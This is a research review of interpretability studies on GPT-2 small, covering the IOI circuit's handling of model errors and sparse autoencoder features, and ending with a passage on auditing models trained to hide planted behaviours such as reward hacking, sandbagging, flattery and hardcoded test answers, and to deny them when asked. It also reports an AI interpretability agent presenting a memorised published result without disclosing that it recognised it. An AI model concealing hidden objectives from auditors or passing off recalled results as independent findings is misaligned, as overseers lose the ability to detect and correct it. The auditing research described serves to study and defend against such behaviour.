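GPT-2 small occasionally gets an IOI sentence wrong, preferring "John" to "Mary". An explanation of how the model chooses between the names should cover these mistakes too, but most tests of the 2022 circuit averaged results over right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues separated them. They generated 100,000 sentences from the 15 templates, and the model preferred the wrong one of the two names in 884. They then replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences, and checked how often the circuit made the same choice as the full model.

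The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names, disagreeing with a wrong answer means giving the right one. The circuit therefore answered correctly on about 85% of the sentences where it should have reproduced a mistake. Its faithfulness was still 0.956, on a scale where 1 means that its average logit difference equals the model's:

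faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_model − *m*_empty)

Here *m* is the average logit difference, and "empty" means that no heads are kept.

### How an average hides nine mistakes

In 1,000 sentences, the model would make about nine mistakes. Suppose it scores the right name 3.6 points above the other name in the 991 sentences it gets right, and 0.5 points below it in the other nine. Its average logit difference is then

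(991 × 3.6 − 9 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 3.563

Now take a circuit that matches the model exactly on the 991 sentences but prefers the right name by 0.5 points in all nine of the others:

(991 × 3.6 + 9 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 3.572

The two averages differ by about a quarter of one percent, although the circuit reproduces none of the model's errors. Counting agreement sentence by sentence hardly helps, because the circuit would still agree with the model 99.1% of the time. Researchers can see the problem only when they score the errors separately.

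Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit misses the model's errors because they tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. They paired errors with correct answers that the model had reached by a similar margin. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors, so close calls do not explain the gap.

The result depends on the choice of ablation. When the researchers replaced the missing signals with those from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors. But its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%, so some of the extra matches may occur because the circuit makes more mistakes overall. When they trained the replacement values to bring the circuit's predictions as close as possible to the model's, the circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the errors.

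Circuits found by automatic search also missed most of the model's errors. Under averaging, a circuit from ACDC reproduced 11.8% of them. The best circuit reproduced 41.7% and kept 6,498 connections, about a fifth of the model's total. It came from EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. These searches were set up to match the model's full output, including its errors, but errors made up only about 1% of their examples. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

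### Sixty-three additions to the circuit

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts among 3,574 combinations of head and position that the 2022 circuit leaves out. They added 63 of them to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the correct answers.

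Adding any more of the model would probably improve the match somewhat, so the researchers also tested random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. They also tried adding a constant bonus to the repeated name's score. With the same loss of correct answers, this reproduced 20.4% of the errors. The chosen additions clearly did better than both.

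The enlarged circuit matches the model much better on errors but only slightly better overall. It reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 in 26,000 sentences. On another 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set for the search.

Most of the recovered errors involve the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The additions carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name but do so less effectively with this information. Passing only the changed S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object's contribution with that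 of "snack" restored the right answer in 107.

Another route changes how the model represents the correct name. Five heads in the first layer alter the information at "Sara", making the name movers less likely to retrieve that name and the negative name movers more likely to retrieve it. Patching this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Wang and colleagues claimed that their circuit did most of the task, and it still does. But their three-step procedure does not use the object, so it cannot explain why "bone" and "snack" lead to different answers.

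### The trouble with "the keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters, although they counted failures differently. GPT-2 small was right on 79.7% of their 300 IOI sentences, compared with 99.1% in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Most of this difference probably comes from the scoring. Zhang and colleagues compared only the two names, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence and required the first word to be the right name. A continuation such as "the" or "his" counted as a failure, just as "John" did. Such continuations are likely common, because the model assigns much of its probability to words other than the two names. The studies also used different sentences; the newer one had four templates and eight objects.

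The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 about other objects. People often give keys to someone described by a role, such as "the driver", so "the" may be a more likely next word in these sentences. Comparing only the model's scores for the two names would show in how many of the 45 sentences it actually confuses them.

The study began as a search for sparse autoencoder features associated with failure. The top feature was on average 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. It had been automatically labelled as detecting cryptographic keys, but in these sentences it responded to the ordinary word "keys". Removing it did not help; the model got two answers right out of 45, compared with three before. In four other random samples of sentences, "the keys" still had failure rates of at least 75%, but a different feature came top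 each time. The model consistently has difficulty with "the keys", but these tests do not show that the original feature is the cause.

### Two circuits with 4% in common

The enlarged IOI circuit is a better description than the original, but it may not be the only good one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different connections. Their program chooses connections by minimising

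task error + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · incompleteness + λ₃ · overlap

Incompleteness is high if the rest of the model can still do the task without the circuit. Overlap counts the connections shared with an earlier circuit, so a large λ₃ pushes the search towards different ones. The researchers tested each circuit with all connections outside it set to zero, which is harsher than replacing the missing signals with averages.

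Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored the right name higher every time. The circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. When they ran the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

The researchers argue that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally, but one of their results makes this less certain. With the first circuit's connections removed, the rest of the model did no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model is switched off.

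The 11 common connections support the first possibility. A circuit with only these connections was right more than 90% of the time, and one with just three of them was right 86.7% of the time. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of the words it attends to. The chain gives it no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. That would be enough to solve most IOI sentences, but the full model solves them differently, since there the same head lowers the score of "Mary".

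Chen and colleagues concluded that even these three connections are not essential, but their evidence does not fully support this. When they excluded all three, the search found no IOI circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. It succeeded only after they split the task into sentences that name the recipient first and sentences that name the recipient second. Within either group, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the name in the same position. Wang and colleagues had mixed the two orders to prevent this shortcut.

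They also removed the connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain if the three connections form a single chain, because cutting a chain twice should do little more damage than cutting it once.

The number of rival circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. A stricter comparison with the model would therefore rule out many of the rival circuits that do the task. The model also made no errors on their IOI sentences, so the circuits never had to reproduce one.

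Still, 34% is far from agreement, and Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. If many connections each add a little to the score for "Mary", different selections of them can give nearly the same total, just as 2 + 1 and 1.5 + 1.5 both equal 3. Larger models have vastly more possible selections. The researchers proved that several faithful circuits with little overlap must exist if certain assumptions hold, including that effects are approximately additive.

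### Identifiability and variance

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data could in principle determine its value. Similarly, a circuit is not identifiable from a test if different circuits would pass that test no matter how many sentences researchers used. Chen and colleagues credit Méloux and colleagues (2025) with formally studying whether a fixed behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. Méloux and colleagues used simpler models and tasks than Chen and colleagues did.

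Another 2025 study, by Méloux and colleagues, concerned a different source of disagreement: variance, or how much an estimate changes from sample to sample. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the study treated the search for a circuit as statistical estimation. It found that the circuits returned by EAP-IG changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

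Using more prompts reduces variance, but it cannot distinguish between two circuits that pass the test on every prompt. Telling them apart requires a stricter test, such as one that checks whether each circuit reproduces the model's errors or its full output.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is the better one. All six had also worked on Zhang's study of errors, so the two papers are not independent.

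They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between a circuit's predictions and the model's. To decide which of two circuits was better, they counted how often each gave the model's own answer on 100 new sentences, filling in missing signals from other sentences. For Greater-Than, they counted valid completions instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this count.

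Some candidates came from editing published circuits, by removing some connections and adding the same number of others. The rest came from four automatic search methods, on four tasks that include IOI and Greater-Than. The table gives the share of pairs misranked under each type of ablation:

| Candidate circuits | Signals from other sentences | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edited | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
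| Greater-Than, edited | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Four tasks, from automatic search | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

Faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than chance at ranking pairs of the edited Greater-Than circuits. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit it ranked higher scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower than the other.

The first column is the fairest test of the score. The final count also used signals from other sentences, so the other two columns partly measure disagreement between types of ablation. Many failures in the first column are small. With 100 sentences and three replacement sources for each, the count changes in steps of a third of a percentage point, and a single answer can determine which circuit ranks higher. Across all four tasks, 333 of the column's 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits differed by at least five points. Because 100 IOI sentences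 contain only about one model error, the count provides almost no evidence about the failures in Zhang's study.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the whole model, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit can therefore score well because it still works with the altered signals. To test this, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and did so again on new sentences.

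In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough to overturn the ranking. This is good evidence that rankings can depend on a few signals outside the circuit. It is less clear how strongly this points to distortion in particular as the cause, because the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair. It would help to know how often the same search can overturn a ranking that was correct to begin with.

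### How much of the 2022 circuit other methods find

Other searches still find many of the 2022 heads. *IPE*, by Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), measures the effect of one whole path from input to output at a time, because testing a single connection also includes the effects of every other path that runs through it. The method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the 2022 circuit, but only 47.6% of its connections.

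The figure for nodes supports the original choice of heads, though it doesn't measure how many others the search selected. With a lower threshold, the search would find more of the known circuit but also more components outside it. The lower figure for connections is less surprising because researchers had defined the connections loosely.

Agreement on which heads matter can also depend on small choices in the comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to predict steps in simple proofs. They found high overlap between the ten most important heads in different versions of their model. But many heads had equal scores, and breaking these ties at random sharply reduced the overlap.

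In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used a toolkit from the company Lexsi Labs to compare six search methods on GPT-2 small. They took the 15 highest-ranked components from each method and counted how many were on a list of 15 heads from the 2022 circuit. Fifteen components chosen at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include one or two of those heads. EAP-IG and two related gradient methods found nine or ten. ACDC found only two, but the toolkit had forced its output to a fixed size, which does not suit that method.

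A sixth method, contextual decomposition, found none, even though its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness. This circuit conflicts with the 2022 circuit less than it seems to. Its 15 highest-ranked components included all 12 of the model's MLPs, and the 2022 circuit also depends on the MLPs, although its list of heads leaves them out. The faithfulness scores also apply to a larger circuit than those 15 components, and the known heads may appear further down the ranking.

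Anani and colleagues tried to reduce the variance directly. They ran EAP-IG on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and kept a connection only if it appeared in nearly all the resulting circuits. This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each prompt has probability *p* of being left out of a subset, and someone changes *r* of the prompts. A subset leaves out all the changed prompts with probability *p*ʳ, and in those cases the change makes no difference. A connection that appeared in more than a share τ of the circuits can therefore lose at most 1 − *p*ʳ of that share, and it keeps its majority if

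τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 0.5

This holds for one changed prompt but not for two when *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the values the researchers used for image models. They used other values for the language tasks.

On IOI, a circuit of only the stable connections, 12.9% of the model's total, still produced the right name every time. Ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% to do the same. More than half of the connections in the ordinary circuit were therefore unnecessary for this score, and their selection may have depended on which prompts the researchers used. The guarantee covers only small changes to the prompts under one search method. Another method could still find a different circuit just as consistently, and producing the right name every time does not show whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors.

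### An AI that already knows the answer

Researchers have also begun to use AI systems for this kind of analysis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It received example sentences and a list of the components in a circuit, then designed and ran experiments to work out what each component does. Another AI model compared the system's explanations with published ones for six circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than. The system appeared competitive with human researchers.

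For IOI, however, Claude already knew the published result. When the researchers asked about the circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads by number and described their roles. It also wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. During the experiments, it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. A reader could easily have mistaken those explanations for an independent replication.

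The researchers tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its explanations became much less accurate once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone does not explain its performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have found the pattern despite the shuffled results, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Even a system with no memory of the paper could not have confirmed the choice of heads, because the researchers supplied the list.

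Haklay and colleagues also devised a check that depends only on the model. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swapped the weights of every pair among 18 of the IOI heads, then scored different groupings of those heads from −1 to 1. A higher score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The 2022 classes scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and Claude's groups averaged 0.03.

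## GPT-2 small, 2023–2026: lists of features learned by sparse autoencoders

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were missing from a catalogue of neurons, and to show that one attention head in GPT-2 small can do several jobs. Both corrections assume that the autoencoder's list of directions describes the model better than the description it replaced. Researchers call the list a dictionary and its entries features, although an entry may not match any unit of the model's computation. One test is to train a second autoencoder on the same frozen model, with a longer list or a different random start, and check whether it learns the same features.

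### The training objective

As on InceptionV1, an SAE approximates an activation vector *x* as a constant plus a sum of directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its feature's activation *fᵢ*. An encoder computes those activations:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *cᵢ*)

The encoder vector *eᵢ* and the constant *cᵢ* determine when feature *i* is active, and *dᵢ* is called its decoder vector. If *x̂* is the approximation, training minimises

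loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy *x* by using thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count provides no gradient for training, so researchers use the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) instead. An SAE could make that sum tiny by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction, so researchers fix the length of each *dᵢ* at 1.

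The L1 penalty also pushes useful activations below their best values. Instead of using this penalty, TopK SAEs, like those Bozoukov trained on InceptionV1, keep a fixed number of features active. Some designs add a third term to the loss to revive features that have stopped activating.

The loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with *x*, or on whether a person can name the features. Two lists that are equally accurate and equally sparse get the same loss.

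### Public lists and what people hoped for

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gave researchers a ready-made set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, describes 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Bloom trained them with an L1 penalty on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The day after the release, someone pointed out an error in the code for reviving inactive features. Bloom investigated and judged that the SAEs were still quite good. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features, lists four more sets from the following five months, including one from OpenAI.

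Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would recover a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) connects this hope to a larger ambition of listing every feature in a model to check, for example, that it will never lie.

The lists preserve most of the information the model needs to predict text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304. They replaced the layer's activations with each SAE's approximation and measured how well the model predicted text, on a scale where zeroing the activations scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%. The smallest SAE scored 91.5% and the largest 98.0%, with only 35 to 44 features active at a time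 on average.

Reconstruction error fell with every doubling of the list's size, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall. The last doubling still reduced it by about 6%, so these measurements don't show a size at which the list is complete.

### Stitching a long list into a short one

A longer list could contain finer versions of the same features, or information that the shorter list lacks. To find out which, Leask and colleagues took features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature contains information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the SAE is probably counting the same information twice. For example, an SAE that already reconstructs a component of size 5 will overshoot to 10 if a second feature for that component is added.

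The researchers could not test every combination, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, while adding features above 0.7 tended to increase it. The cutoff is a fairly loose rule of thumb, since even two directions 45 degrees apart have a similarity of about 0.71.

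Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE was missing information about the phrase, since its error was 0.59 higher on text that activates this feature than on other text, compared with 0.29 higher for the second-smallest.

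The other 879 features had matches, but often not one to one. Some features of the smaller SAE had split into several narrower ones, as researchers had seen before. More surprisingly, some features of the larger SAE each resembled several features of the smaller one, as if these had merged.

### Features inside features

The sparsity penalty can explain the merging. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. With a list of six features, a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". With a list of nine, each combination can have its own feature, so the same square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the penalty with the six-feature list is 2λ. Their sum has length √2, so the penalty with a single "blue square" feature is only about 1.41λ. The longer list has a lower penalty, although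 it contains no new information and no longer has separate features for colours and shapes.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE has 2,304 entries of its own and approximates each direction as a sum of, on average, four of them. For example, it splits a feature that responds to Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

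To check whether such decompositions make sense, researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features they came from. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The set of parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that some features in a long list are combinations of features in a shorter one.

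But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may lie outside those six parts. The parts also may not be basic, because the meta-SAE, like the original SAE, favours sparse descriptions and has a size that researchers chose. The result is evidence against treating a feature as indivisible, but it doesn't establish what the indivisible units would be, or whether there are any.

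### Different random starts

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed, keeping the model, the text and its order the same. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

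For an SAE with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a language model roughly the size of GPT-2 small, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that is easy to describe may not appear in another SAE.

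Agreement is higher on GPT-2 small. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of features when they compared SAEs of the same size, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose suspected that the type of SAE was part of the reason. In their tests on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

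A much larger experiment supports them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7, each with 16,384 features. For each feature they estimated the probability that a similar one appears in another run:

*p̂* = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75, so two runs shared roughly three quarters of their features. They called a feature stable if *p̂* was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, then compared types of SAE on the same layer:

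| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With a similar number of active features, TopK reconstructs the activations better than L1 but is less reproducible. The L1 features are also more stable in the middle two rows, where the two methods have nearly the same accuracy, so worse reconstruction alone doesn't explain their stability. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable.

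The unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing sets of stable features harmed predictions far more than removing sets of unstable features four times as large. Stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often, so the difference in set size more than offset the difference in activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

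The control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features that SAEs found in it were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything GPT-2 learned.

### Days of the week in a circle

Features can also fail to recur because the model stores something with no preferred set of directions. In a plane, any two directions that aren't parallel can serve as axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

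In GPT-2 small, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another. This is much weaker agreement than if both runs had produced the same list of features. The region has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768 by the researchers' measure, so even random regions of that size would overlap considerably.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found a clearer case. They grouped the features of Bloom's SAEs by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result in two dimensions. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in calendar order.

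If Monday is day 0, day *k* sits at roughly

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

A single direction gives only one coordinate of each day's position on this circle. Along the first axis, Monday is at 1, while Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, so that axis can't distinguish them. Turning the direction can separate them, but no straight line can keep the week in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* used the same circle to argue that the positions of features carry information that a plain list leaves out.

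It is unclear whether GPT-2 small uses its circular representations of days and months. Engels and colleagues tested it on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and it got 8 of 49 right, which is about chance. It got 10 of 144 right on similar questions about months. They therefore ran their causal tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which did much better. In the early layers of those models, moving the representation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

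They also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because in Mistral "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

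They concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states. When they moved around it in small steps from an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They saw the same pattern in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but results from those models can't establish that it holds in GPT-2 small. Days are an easy case for separate states, since there are only seven.

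### How straight directions cover a curve

An SAE can describe a curved structure in several ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three. Applied to the weekday circle, they would look like this:

- In capture, a few features act as shared axes for the whole circle.
- In shattering, each day has its own feature.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group describes the whole.

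On Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found dilution. Some features for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they were active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. Each label could be accurate without showing that the years form one structure. Dilution may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into overlapping stretches.

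It creates a problem for the search that found the circles, too. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, but features for opposite sides of a circle may point in very different ones. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. With *sᵢ* = 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, they fitted

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼ* *sᵢ* *sⱼ* + Σ *hᵢ* *sᵢ*)

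where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number *hᵢ* accounts for how common a feature is. *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the rest. Strong values of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same structure.

In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, this method clearly separated the groups, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, but Engels and colleagues had wondered why they found so few interpretable structures, and their grouping method may have missed some in GPT-2 small.

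### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes for each task. When they used single features to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied with the property. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work on curved structures took place, also calls SAEs useful for people who remember their limits. Goodfire has since proposed a successor to SAEs that treats a concept as having several dimensions.

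Work on the IOI circuit illustrates this defence. Kissane and colleagues used SAE features to hypothesize that GPT-2 small tracks whether a repeated name comes before or after "and", then tested this without the SAE by changing the sentences. Their result would stand even if another SAE had none of those features.

Researchers can also make a list more reproducible across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE, which they trained briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But a feature that recurs in every run can still be a combination like "Einstein".

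### What survives a new size or seed

| Statement about GPT-2 small | New dictionary size | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain a direction like this one | Often: 57% of the features in a list of 1,536 have a match in a list of 768 | Usually: 94% match with an L1 penalty, about 75% with TopK |
| This feature is a basic unit | No: features split and merge | Recurrence cannot establish this |
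| This list is complete | No: longer lists add information | No: TopK runs find some different features |
| Days, months and years form circles | Untested, but likely: in larger models the weekday circle is visible without an SAE | Untested, but likely for the same reason |

Claims that the model lacks a feature are the most likely to be overturned. Someone working only from the list of 768 features could have reported that layer 8 of GPT-2 small has no feature for "make sure", but the next list includes one.

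## What interpretability audits of current models claim

An auditor who looks inside a model and reports no hidden problem is claiming that something is absent, and longer lists of features easily overturned claims of that kind about GPT-2 small. The value of a clean report depends on how often the auditor's tools find a problem when there is one. Researchers measure this by training a model to misbehave in a specific way and conceal it, then counting how often auditors who haven't been told what the misbehavior is identify it.

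### Planted behaviours

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Another game from 2025 used models that deliberately underperform on tests, and sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to identify them.

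People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 models for it to examine, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into the code.

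The researchers planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method gave the models evasive replies to imitate, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining each behaviour with each way of planting it and each method of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

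In each run, the agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

Black-box tools use only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools use its activations. The white-box tools included an SAE, which listed the most active features on 50 general prompts; the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into word predictions; and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two white-box tools were forms of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

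With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the audited model's activations. In this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text, outside the chat format. Two other black-box tools with a helper model reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent often failed to use them at all, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

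The white-box tools did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | White-box average compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points lower |

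One tool, honesty steering, pulls down the average in the first row. It scored 11 points below chat alone on those models, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 11 points above chat alone. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The SAE helped little overall, but it clearly helped on a model with a bias against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It found the bias in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper. On one of the models that fake programming solutions, the SAE returned a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and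 did not form the right hypothesis.

Goodfire had trained that SAE on the original Llama, before anyone planted a behaviour in it, so its list of features may lack those that the planting created. Results with a different list might have been better or worse.

These success rates are generous because the agent was told there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model without one.

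### What a clean result is worth

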